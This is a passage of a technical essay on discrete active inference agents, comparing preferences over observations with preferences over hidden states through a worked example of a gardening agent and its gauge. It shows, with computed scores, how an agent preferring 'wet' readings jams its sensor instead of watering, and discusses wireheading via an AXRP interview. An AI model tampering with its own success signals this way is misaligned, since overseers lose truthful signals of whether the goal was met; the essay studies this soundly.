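# Preferences over observations, hidden states and trajectories in discrete active inference, and the pointers problem

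## How a discrete active inference agent models the world and holds goals

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and decision-making. It grew out of computational neuroscience, particularly the free energy principle, Karl Friston's account of how living things stay within the narrow range of conditions they can survive. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists applications ranging from eye movements and reading to addiction, navigation and video games. In all of them, an agent has a probabilistic model of its world and a probability distribution describing what it should bring about, and it favours actions whose predicted results are close to that distribution. The discrete version divides time into steps and gives every variable a finite list of possible values, so a few tables of numbers can specify an entire agent.

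A designer who builds such an agent has to write the goal into one of those tables, and each table ranges over a particular variable, such as a sensor reading or a condition of the world that the agent can only infer from sensor readings. The designer therefore has to choose which variable the goal attaches to, and that variable may not stand for what the designer meant. For example, a gardener who wants wet soil might write down "the gauge reads wet", but the gauge can read wet when the soil is dry.

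### The world and the agent's model of it

The real soil, the real gauge and the physics connecting them make up the *generative process*, the environment that produces the agent's observations. The *generative model* is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states change and cause observations. A *hidden state* (or latent state) is a variable in that model that the agent never observes and must infer. An *observation* (or outcome) is a value that the agent's sensors deliver.

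The generative model and the generative process have similar names, but *A Variational Approach to Scripts* identifies only two links between them: the data, which the world generates, and the actions, which the agent selects. The agent or its designer constructs everything else in the model. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced a widely available Python library for building these agents, requires only that the environment accept the agent's actions and return observations of a kind the model covers. The environment need not have discrete states.

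In their own worked example, the agent's model doesn't match the environment. The model gives the third of three hidden states about a 45% chance of producing the third observation, while the code for the environment picks among the three observations with equal probability. The program still runs, because nothing in the loop requires the model to be right. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) note in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* that a model also normally has far fewer states than the environment. Da Costa and colleagues go further and allow that hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world".

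The usual form of the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Three tables specify it:

- The likelihood matrix **A** holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Each column belongs to one state and sums to one.
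- The transition matrix **B** holds the probability of each next hidden state given the present one, with a separate table for each action.
- The initial-state prior **D** holds the probability of each hidden state at the first step, before any observation arrives.

Multiplied together, they give the probability of any complete history of states and observations under a given sequence of actions:

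$$P(o_{1:T}, s_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T-1}) = P(s_1)\prod_{\tau=1}^{T} P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)\prod_{\tau=2}^{T} P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1})$$

Here $P(s_1)$ comes from D, $P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)$ from A and $P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1})$ from B. People call the model generative because it can also produce imaginary histories, by drawing a first state from D, an observation from A, a next state from B and so on.

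### The soil and the gauge

A small case is enough to separate the possible goals. An agent looks after a bed of soil, which is either wet or dry. It cannot sense the soil directly. It has a gauge, which is either intact or jammed, and which reads "wet" or "dry". An intact gauge reads correctly 90% of the time. A jammed gauge reads "wet" whatever the soil is like. The hidden state is the combination of soil and gauge, so there are four hidden states and two observations, and A looks like this:

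| | Wet soil, intact gauge | Dry soil, intact gauge | Wet soil, jammed gauge | Dry soil, jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads "wet" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge reads "dry" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent starts with dry soil and an intact gauge and knows it, so D puts probability 1 on that state. It chooses once, between two actions. "Water" gives wet soil with probability 0.8 and leaves the gauge intact. "Jam" leaves the soil dry and jams the gauge. These transitions are the only part of B that affects the decision.

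The designer wants wet soil. We assume for now that the real bed and gauge behave exactly as these tables describe, so no failure can come from an inaccurate model.

### One turn of the cycle

At each step the agent receives an observation, works out what state the world is probably in, predicts where each available course of action would lead, scores those predictions, and acts. The action changes the generative process, which produces a new observation, and the cycle starts again. Heins's *Tutorial 1*, a guide to building such an agent from scratch, gives nearly the same sequence of steps.

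Inferring the hidden state is an application of Bayes' rule. The agent takes its previous belief, pushes it through B for the action it has just taken, and reweights the result by how well each state explains the new observation:

$$Q(s_t) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t)\sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,Q(s_{t-1})$$

In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution over some variable, and the term does not imply a conscious opinion. Calculating beliefs exactly takes too much computation in large models, so the agent approximates them by minimising variational free energy, which measures how badly the approximate belief and the model together account for the observations so far. The expected free energy used in planning is a different quantity.

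The agent predicts using the same tables, but without a new observation. A *policy* is a sequence of actions that the agent evaluates before acting, and here each policy is one action long. The agent uses B to predict hidden states and A to turn those into predicted observations. If the agent waters, the soil is wet with probability 0.8, and the gauge reads "wet" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it jams the gauge, the soil is dry and the gauge reads "wet", both with probability 1.

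The agent scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, G, where lower is better. G combines closeness to the preferences with the reduction of uncertainty, so an agent may gather information before it tries to change anything. The exact formula depends on which variable the preferences cover. G is the standard objective, but some work reformulates or replaces it. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) builds on work that recasts minimising G as minimising variational free energy in a model with extra priors that favour gathering information. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) drops G and plans with a single divergence that covers both perception and action.

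The agent chooses an action by first turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of a policy $\pi$ proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$. Two policies scoring 1 and 2 would get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent draws a policy at random from these probabilities, carries out only its first action, and plans again at the next step. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action and takes the most probable action. With two actions and ten steps to plan, there are already 1,024 policies, so serious applications have to search selectively.

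The agent updates its beliefs again after acting. If it has watered the soil and the gauge then reads "wet", it raises its probability of wet soil from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If it has jammed the gauge, it also sees a "wet" reading but still believes the soil is dry, because a jammed gauge reads "wet" whether or not the soil is. Its beliefs about the soil are correct in both cases, so if it chooses "jam", the cause must be its goal.

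### Entropy and divergence

G needs a measure of uncertainty and a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *Entropy* does the first job:

$$H[P] = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. An intact gauge over wet soil gives its two readings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy of the reading is about 0.33 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. A jammed gauge has an entropy of zero because its reading is completely predictable, even though that reading gives no information about the soil.

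The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, does the second:

$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If Q gives heads a probability of 0.5 and P gives it 0.9, the divergence of Q from P is about 0.51 nats. The divergence of P from Q is about 0.37 nats, so the order matters. In planning, Q is the distribution a policy is predicted to produce, and P is the distribution the designer wants.

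If P gives zero probability to something that Q makes possible, the divergence is infinite. This happens in a small grid world in Heins's tutorial, where the agent stands in the middle cell and the preferences assign probability 1 to the cell on its right. Moving right scores 0, and moving left scores 36.84. The 36.84 is the natural logarithm of 10¹⁶ and comes from the way the code keeps its logarithms finite, not from the grid. Da Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their distributions to be strictly positive, and a designer is wise to do the same with preferences.

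### Why the goal is a probability distribution

Most planning systems express a goal as a reward, a number attached to each result. Active inference uses a *preference distribution*, C, which gives high probability to what the designer wants the agent to bring about. The reason is partly theoretical. If perception means inferring the causes of present sensations, action can mean fulfilling predictions about future ones, and Kenny presents this as a way to explain behaviour without importing goals, rewards or utilities from outside. Heins and colleagues give the example of body temperature. If a model gives high probability to observing 37 degrees, its preferences are realised when the body's sensors register that temperature.

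There is also a simpler reason to express the goal as a probability distribution, which is that predictions already take that form. The KL divergence then measures the distance between prediction and goal in nats, the same unit used for entropy, so the distance and the uncertainty can be added in G. No separate weight seems necessary to trade off achieving goals against gaining information.

The exchange rate has not really gone away, though. It sits in how sharply C peaks. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) makes this explicit by converting a reward function R into preferences:

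$$C_\beta(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$$

If wet soil has a reward of 1 and dry soil a reward of 0, wet soil gets a preference of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 3. Someone has to choose β, which changes the strength of the agent's motivation but not the ranking. As β approaches infinity, all the probability moves onto the states with the highest reward. The paper proves that minimising G then also maximises expected reward, at least for an agent that observes its states directly.

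Unless C puts all its probability on one outcome, the divergence taken by itself favours matching C over making the preferred outcome as likely as possible. Suppose C gives wet soil a probability of 0.9. A policy predicted to produce wet soil with probability 0.9 has zero divergence from C, while a policy certain to produce it has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. Few designers intend this when they choose 0.9, though the effect shrinks as C becomes more concentrated on the preferred outcome.

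### Forecast and target

A more serious problem with writing a goal as a probability distribution is that it then looks exactly like a belief on paper. Many researchers have embraced this resemblance. Da Costa and colleagues say that an agent's model may include an "optimism bias", which makes preferred sensations more probable. In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues identify such a biased model as the main difference between active inference and control as inference, a related framework that keeps the model accurate and represents rewards with an extra variable. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the result of biasing the model as a blend of reward-driven and accurate perception.

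Taken literally, a blend like that would badly mislead the gardener. Suppose a second agent has no idea whether the soil is wet, so it starts with a probability of 0.5. When its intact gauge reads "dry", Bayes' rule correctly lowers the probability of wet soil to 0.1. If a preference of 0.95 for wet soil replaces the 0.5, the same reading leaves that probability at about 0.68. The agent now believes the soil is probably wet because it was built to want wet soil, and it has lost most of its reason to water.

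Working agents avoid this because they use preferences only to choose policies. Heins and colleagues explain that preferences can make a difference only to future observations, because only those are still undetermined. They also describe C as an additional prior inside the generative model, but the joint distribution they give has no factor for C. The joint distribution in pymdp's current guide to building generative models also lacks one, consisting of a prior over policies plus A, B and D.

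In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) argue that C is not part of the generative model, because a generative model contains exactly one overall distribution over observations and the other tables already determine it. Once the gardening agent waters, for example, A, B and D give a "wet" reading a probability of 0.74. A designer's preference of 0.95 for that reading is a second distribution over the same variable, and one model can't contain both. They suggest that the confusion came partly from notation, because some papers shortened the preference $P(o;C)$ to $P(o)$, which is also the natural way to write the model's prediction. At least one earlier paper, by Parr and Friston in 2019, equated the preference with the prediction.

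They fix this by giving each distribution its own name. The *forecast* $F(o, s \mid a)$ predicts future states and observations. It is computed from the agent's current belief about the hidden state, using B to predict later states and A to predict the observations they produce. The *target* $T(o, s \mid a)$ encodes the states and observations that the agent is supposed to reach. G compares the forecast with the target. Van Oostrum and colleagues likewise treat the preference distribution as given to the agent and separate from the generative model.

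*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still follows the older usage and treats preferred future observations as an extension of the generative model, though it gives them their own symbol. The distinction between forecast and target may be mostly a matter of notation for someone running a simulation. It matters to a designer asking what a goal refers to, because forecasts and targets can fail in different ways. More observations may correct a bad forecast, which is a mistake about the world, but they can't correct a bad target, because nothing in the cycle compares the target with what the designer wanted.

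The two distributions share the same variables. The target can only assign probability to things in the model, so the designer of the gardening agent cannot use "wet soil" to mean the actual soil outside. Da Costa and colleagues allow preferences over observations or over hidden states. The designer sets two probabilities for observations, one for each gauge reading, or four for hidden states, including one for wet soil with a jammed gauge.

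## Preferences over observations

Designers of discrete active inference agents usually put the preference distribution on observations. For the gardening agent this means a distribution $C_o$ over the two gauge readings, with no mention of soil. The expected free energy of a one-step policy is then

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_o(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

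where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. *Risk* is the divergence of the readings the agent predicts from the readings the designer prefers. *Ambiguity* is the entropy of each column of A, averaged over the hidden states the agent expects to reach. A longer policy has one such score for each future step, and G is their sum.

### Information gain and pragmatic value

The same quantity has another form, which makes it clearer why these agents explore:

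$$\begin{aligned}
G(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(o\mid\pi) - \ln C_o(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o\mid s)\big] \\
&= -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln\frac{P(o\mid s)}{Q(o\mid\pi)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln C_o(o)\big] \\
&= -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s\mid o,\pi)}{Q(s\mid\pi)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln C_o(o)\big] \\
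&= -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln C_o(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation starts by writing out the definitions of divergence and entropy. It then groups the two terms that come from the agent's model and leaves the preference on its own. The third line swaps the fractions using Bayes' rule. If a state makes an observation three times as probable, the observation makes that state three times as probable. This leaves the average divergence between the agent's belief about the state after the observation and its belief before it. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) give the same chain of equalities but mark one step as approximate, because a working agent's updated beliefs are usually approximate.

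*Pragmatic value* (or extrinsic value) is higher for policies that lead to preferred readings. It is an expected utility in which the utility of a reading is the natural log of its probability under $C_o$, so a reading with ten times the probability is worth about 2.3 nats more. *Information gain* (or epistemic value) is higher for policies whose observations would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. When the agent is already certain of the state, information gain is zero for every policy, and the choice of policy depends only on preferences.

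Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues illustrate the difference between information gain and low ambiguity with a noisy discotheque and with closing one's eyes. The discotheque is ambiguous, because even someone who knew exactly what was going on could not predict the next sound. Closing one's eyes is unambiguous, because it reliably leads to darkness, but it is no more informative. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so it is low in both cases. The entropy of the predicted observations is a term in risk, where the preferences can outweigh it.

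The standard demonstration of information gain uses a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, ran it 200 times. The goal distribution assigned a probability of 0.998 to observing a reward and was flat over everything else the agent could observe, including its location and the cue. An agent minimising G always visited the cue first and then went to the correct arm. A planner that places no value on information reached the correct arm in 82% of trials. The cue was worth visiting only because it helped the agent observe the reward later, as a designer would hope.

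### The gauge scores

The gardening agent does much worse. Suppose the designer writes a strong preference for a "wet" reading, $C_o$ = (wet 0.99, dry 0.01). If the agent waters, it expects a "wet" reading with probability 0.74, so the risk is

$$0.74\ln\frac{0.74}{0.99} + 0.26\ln\frac{0.26}{0.01} = 0.632 \text{ nats}$$

The gauge stays intact, so the ambiguity is 0.325 nats whether or not the watering works. If the agent jams the gauge, the reading is certain to be "wet", so the risk is ln(1/0.99), or 0.010 nats, and the ambiguity is zero. The table also gives the scores for a milder preference.

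| Preference for a "wet" reading | Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Water | 0.632 | 0.325 | 0.957 |
| 0.99 | Jam | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | Water | 0.104 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | Jam | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

The agent chooses jamming under both preferences. With the preference at 0.9, the risks are almost equal, because watering produces too few "wet" readings to match the target and jamming produces too many. The choice then depends on ambiguity, which is lower for jamming because a jammed gauge is perfectly predictable.

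In the other form of G, watering has an information gain of 0.248 nats, because the reading would help the agent find out whether the watering had worked. Jamming has none. Pragmatic value favours jamming by 0.571 nats, which outweighs the information gain and leaves jamming ahead by 0.323 nats. Both forms give this total, and they suggest different reasons for the jamming only because they divide it differently. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the agent jams the gauge because it dislikes uncertainty.

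Weakening the preference to below about 0.72 makes the agent water. At 0.7, for example, pragmatic value still favours jamming the gauge, but by slightly less than the value of learning whether the watering worked. If watering always worked, the agent would have nothing to learn from the gauge and would jam it at any preference above 0.5, so making watering more reliable would make this agent less likely to water.

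Adjusting the weight on information doesn't help much either. With the preference at 0.99, the agent would have to value information gain at nearly five times the standard weight before it watered. Kouw proposes calculating the weight instead of fixing it at one. Under this proposal, the agent's expected information gain must be at least as large as the entropy of the goal distribution, and the weight rises above zero only if the gain would otherwise be too small. A sharp goal has little entropy, here 0.056 nats. Even with no weight on information, the gardening agent chooses "water" with enough probability to expect a gain of 0.058 nats. This already satisfies the constraint, so the weight drops to zero and jamming becomes even more attractive.

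### How C moved from final states to observations

Early discrete models defined goals over hidden states rather than observations. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, used a vector **c** for the probability of each hidden state at the end of the task. Their example was the mountain car problem, in which a car has to park on a hillside too steep for its engine and must first climb the opposite slope to gather speed. The hidden states were combinations of position and velocity, and **c** specified where the car should end up. The agent then inferred a sequence of actions that would take it there from its present state.

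The vector had the same role in Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*. Their agent played a waiting game in which it could accept a low offer or hold out for a high one that might never come. Having accepted a high offer was one of the hidden states. The value of a policy was the negative divergence between the final states it could reach and the final states in **c**, which the paper splits into two parts:

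$$-D_{KL}[P(s_T\mid s_t,\pi)\,\|\,\mathbf{c}] = H[P(s_T\mid s_t,\pi)] + \mathbb{E}_{P(s_T\mid s_t,\pi)}[\ln \mathbf{c}(s_T)]$$

The first part is an exploration bonus for keeping several final states possible, and the second is expected utility. The bonus is not information gain, because it depends only on how varied the final states are, and the agent could receive it without learning anything from its observations. There is also no ambiguity term.

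By 2017, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues were defining utility as the logarithm of the prior probability of an *outcome*, at each time step and not only at the end. They trace their version of G to work from 2015. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) and *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018) also define extrinsic value on outcomes. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) list C, which had earlier referred to a different variable, as the "outcome prior".

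The move came mainly from how these papers derived G. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which is the improbability of an *observation* under the agent's model. To let the agent plan, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues extended free energy to future observations. The derivation leaves a term for the probability of those observations, and they used it to encode the agent's preferences. Preferred observations then count as evidence for the agent's model of the world, which lets the theory describe perception and action as serving the same end.

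Parr and Friston add that the agent has information to gain only because it has to infer hidden states. Friston, Adams and Montague made a similar argument in 2012, saying that real agents cannot know how their actions affect hidden states, so action has to depend on what they observe. But in the same paper they defined the goal in terms of a hidden state. They were explaining how an agent selects its next movement, and they evidently did not think that limited access to hidden states at that stage ruled out goals about them.

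### Generalised free energy

In the usual scheme, C affects only the choice of policy. Parr and Friston compare this with an alternative in which C becomes part of the generative model itself. They treat future observations as hidden variables that time will reveal, and multiply the ordinary likelihood of each future observation by its preference. One quantity, *generalised free energy*, then governs both belief and action. For a future step it is

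$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \text{complexity} + \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity}$$

where risk and ambiguity have the same form as before. Complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs about future states from what its transition tables predict. It acts as a charge for optimism.

The agent really is optimistic, because its preferences now pull its beliefs about the future towards whatever would produce preferred observations. They do not affect its beliefs about the past, since its preferences over past observations are flat. In a T-maze simulation, both versions of the agent visited the cue and then collected the reward. At the start, however, the usual agent believed it would go to the cue and stay there, while the generalised agent believed it would end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

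In the gardening example, with the preference at 0.99, the generalised rule raises the agent's confidence that watering will produce wet soil from 0.8 to about 0.97. The agent has no evidence for this increase, only a preference for a "wet" reading. Watering now scores 0.66 instead of 0.957, which is still far worse than 0.010 for jamming. Champion, Bowman and colleagues' objection that one model cannot contain both a forecast and a target applies directly to this construction. The goal still refers to the same thing in both schemes, though, because C covers gauge readings in each.

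### The case for observations

The gauge example shows a weakness of observation preferences, but there are good reasons to use them. One is that the designer can specify them without a finished model of the world's hidden states. The sensors determine the list of possible observations, so $C_o$ keeps its meaning while the agent revises its states, splits one into two or learns a new likelihood matrix. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020) goes further, arguing that the agent's model need not capture the true causal structure behind its observations and should instead suit the agent's preferences and the interactions they call for. The agent still needs a working model to predict which observations its actions will bring.

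Preferences over observations also suit models of organisms. Da Costa and colleagues begin from the idea that an organism survives by keeping its *sensations* within a hospitable range. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) describes an agent called Bob. The hidden state is whether his stomach is full or empty. His brain monitors ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases during starvation, and he prefers to observe low ghrelin, the sensation of being fed. The paper also describes his goal as keeping his stomach full. Eating usually achieves both, but a drug that suppressed ghrelin would satisfy Bob's preferences while his stomach was empty.

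Finally, the agent can check an observation without inference. It can see whether the gauge reads "wet", but it can only estimate whether the soil is wet, and that estimate may be wrong. Preferences over observations therefore help if the worry is that the agent will deceive itself about whether it has succeeded. The gardening agent never had that problem, however, because after jamming the gauge it can confirm that it has exactly what $C_o$ describes.

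### The picture of a cup

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan raises the same difficulty. Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explains that someone who predicts seeing a cup in their hand can reduce the prediction error by picking one up. Filan asks why they wouldn't just look at a picture of their hand holding the cup.

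Kulveit replies that such convincing pictures are rare, and that a static one would not fit the viewer's model of the world. But he doesn't think the system is hard to fool. In rubber hand experiments, an assistant hides a person's real hand and touches it in time with a visible rubber one. People begin to treat the rubber hand as their own, and react if someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit suggests that if perfect illusions were easy to make, people might fall more often into "wireheading traps", where they get the signal of success without the success.

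Filan presses Kulveit on why prediction errors move the hand instead of simply redirecting the eyes. Kulveit replies that the difference is at the body's periphery, where muscles can contract to fit a prediction while photoreceptors only transmit signals. This explains how a prediction can produce movement, but not why the agent should make the movement its designer intended, since turning the head towards a picture also uses muscles.

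The rubber hand illusion is also a different kind of failure from the jammed gauge. People in the experiment are mistaken about which hand is theirs, and a better model of the world would protect them. The gardening agent already has a perfect model and jams the gauge anyway, because risk over observations depends only on which readings arrive, not on what caused them.

Kulveit's account of where preferences come from helps explain why this arrangement might work better in animals. He says an active inference system on its own would mostly try to make its environment more predictable. The original literature adds "fixed priors", a name he considers "super unfortunate" because people normally expect a prior to change with evidence. For example, evolution may have fixed the brain's prediction about body temperature signals. When the body cools, the brain cannot remove the error by getting used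 to the cold, so the error persists until the animal warms up.

He guesses that evolution built chemical control systems long before it built large brains, and later connected the brain to signals those systems already produced. Desirable states of the world would then not have had to be specified in terms of concepts that did not yet exist in the brain. DNA may have room to specify food, mating and bodily integrity, but not a career, and the brain learns the rest. For example, a person comes to expect to wear a jacket outside when it is ten degrees, and that expectation leads them to pick up the jacket on the way out.

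On this account, a preference over bodily signals works because the signals usually track what matters for survival and the animal has few ways to forge them. An engineered agent may have many ways to forge its signals. Kulveit's remark that the senses have to agree suggests a partial defence. Suppose the gardener has a second gauge, equally accurate but impossible to jam, and a separate preference of 0.99 for a "wet" reading on each. Watering now scores 2.05 and jamming the first gauge scores 4.16, because the second gauge will probably read "dry", so the agent waters. If it later discovers a way to jam both gauges, that policy scores 0.02 and the agent would choose it instead.

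## Preferences over hidden states

A second gauge does not solve the problem, because a preference over readings leaves out the soil however many gauges there are. The designer can instead place the preference distribution on hidden states. In the gardening example, $C_s$ assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of soil and gauge, and the expected free energy of a one-step policy becomes

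$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)]}_{\text{risk over states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Ambiguity is the same as before, but risk now measures how far the agent's predicted distribution over hidden states, $Q(s\mid\pi)$, diverges from $C_s$. This comparison does not use the likelihood matrix A.

Da Costa and colleagues write both kinds of risk as short calculations. If $\mathbf{s}$ lists the predicted probabilities of the hidden states, then

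$$\text{risk over states} = \mathbf{s}\cdot(\ln\mathbf{s}-\ln C), \qquad \text{risk over observations} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}\cdot(\ln\mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}-\ln C)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They use the letter C in both formulas, although the first C has one entry per state and the second has one per observation. For the gardener, that means four numbers or two. Anyone reading a published model has to check which it is.

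### Scoring the soil

Suppose the designer gives a preference of 0.98 to wet soil with an intact gauge, and 0.01 to dry soil with either kind of gauge.

| | Wet soil, intact gauge | Dry soil, intact gauge | Wet soil, jammed gauge | Dry soil, jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference $C_s$ | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Predicted if the agent waters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted if the agent jams the gauge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

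The zero preference for wet soil with a jammed gauge is risky, since any policy that might lead there would get an infinite score. Neither action can lead there, so it does no harm in this case.

If the agent waters, the risk is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.98} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} = 0.437 \text{ nats}$$

Adding the ambiguity of 0.325 gives a score of 0.762. If the agent jams the gauge, the risk is ln(1/0.01), or 4.605, and the ambiguity is zero. The agent therefore waters. Even if it sampled its policy from the softmax probabilities, it would water about 98% of the time.

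The world, the agent's model and its predictions are the same as when it jammed the gauge. Its choice has reversed because the model has a separate state for dry soil with a jammed gauge, the designer gave that state a low preferred probability, and jamming leads there with certainty. If the model had merged that state with wet soil because both usually produce a "wet" reading, the designer could not have preferred one to the other, and the agent would have gone back to jamming. It would also have jammed the gauge if the designer had moved about a third of the total preference from wet soil to dry soil with a jammed gauge.

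With preferences over hidden states, making watering perfectly reliable also improves the score, from 0.762 to 0.345, whereas it gave an agent with preferences over readings even less reason to water.

The ambiguity term still favours jamming the gauge. If watering worked less than about 4% of the time, the soil would almost certainly stay dry whatever the agent did, and it would jam the gauge to make the reading predictable. The designer can prevent this by giving dry soil with a jammed gauge a preference below about 0.007 instead of 0.01. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the same term is more useful because it draws the agent towards food, where observations fully reveal a hidden food state.

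### Conditions that leave no trace

The main advantage of preferences over hidden states is that they can distinguish between states that produce the same observations. For example, a gauge jammed on "wet" gives the same reading whether the soil is wet or dry. The two states therefore have identical columns in A, and no preference over readings can favour one of them.

Suppose the gauge is already jammed when the agent starts work, and the agent can only water or wait. It will see "wet" either way, so with preferences over readings, watering and waiting get the same score. With a $C_s$ that favours wet soil whatever the condition of the gauge, the agent waters, because it can predict from B, without a reading, that watering will probably work.

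The same goes for Bob, the agent who preferred to observe low levels of the hunger hormone ghrelin. If he preferred a full stomach instead, a drug that suppressed ghrelin would no longer satisfy him, provided his model included the drug.

### Deriving G from preferred states

In the appendix to their 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston also give a theoretical argument for this form. They assume that an agent reaches its preferred distribution over states at some future time, and derive risk over states plus ambiguity from that assumption. Champion and colleagues find that the derivation justifies only the state form.

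Da Costa and colleagues give a derivation from a similar starting point, which is easier to follow if the agent already knows A. Let $Q(\pi)$ be the probability that the agent chooses each policy, and let $Q(s)$ be the probability that it ends up in each state, averaged over policies. Then give ambiguity an adjustable weight $w$:

$$G_w(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

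Choose $w$ so that the weighted ambiguity, averaged over policies, equals the uncertainty that an onlooker who knew only the final state would have about which policy the agent had followed. Averaging the whole score over policies then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G_w(\pi)] &= \mathbb{E}_{Q(s,\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln C_s(s) - \ln Q(\pi\mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{Q(s,\pi)}\big[-\ln Q(\pi) + \ln Q(s) - \ln C_s(s)\big] \\
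&= H[Q(\pi)] + D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,C_s(s)]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from Bayes' rule. The final divergence is zero exactly when the agent ends up in each state as often as $C_s$ specifies. Then the policies' average score equals the average of $-\ln Q(\pi)$. This motivates the softmax rule, which makes a policy less probable the higher its score.

The derivation relies on the strong assumption that the agent succeeds in matching its preferences. The gardening agent can't do this, because watering works 80% of the time and so no policy will produce wet soil 98% of the time.

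The algebra also doesn't fix the weight on ambiguity, $w$, at one. In the garden example, the onlooker can always tell from the final state which action the agent took, so $w$ is zero and ambiguity drops out. Da Costa and colleagues identify this case with KL control, an existing engineering method. They justify a weight of one by appealing to the free energy principle's account of living systems, which may not persuade someone designing gardening software.

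Kenny derives the state form differently, from the variational free energy an agent should expect from future observations. He objects that this derivation has to assume, as an approximation, that seeing an observation doesn't change the agent's belief about the state. The usual derivation of the observation form needs this approximation and a second one, which together make states and observations independent. The agent would then have no information to gain, even though information gain is the formula's main attraction. Without either approximation, the entropy of the predicted observations replaces ambiguity.

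For the gardener, these disagreements change the score for watering but not the decision. Watering scores 0.437 with risk alone, 0.762 with ambiguity added, and 1.010 with Kenny's entropy term in place of ambiguity, if $C_s$ is the distribution to match. Jamming scores 4.605 in all three cases.

The observation form is less well justified than the state form. Champion and colleagues find no rigorous derivation of it. They show that, when the two kinds of preference are compatible, the state form never gives a lower score than the observation form, but a reason to minimise the state form is not automatically a reason to minimise the observation form.

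With G defined over states, however, Champion and colleagues could not recover the split into information gain and pragmatic value. They could recover an expression that includes a bonus for keeping several future states possible, like the one in the 2013 waiting game. Watering gets a bonus of 0.50 nats only because it may fail. If the agent could also choose a reliable way of watering, that action would get no such bonus, although in this example its lower risk would more than compensate.

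*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* extends its result on rewards to agents that must infer their states, if their inference is exact and their preferences become arbitrarily sharp.

### The model has to come first

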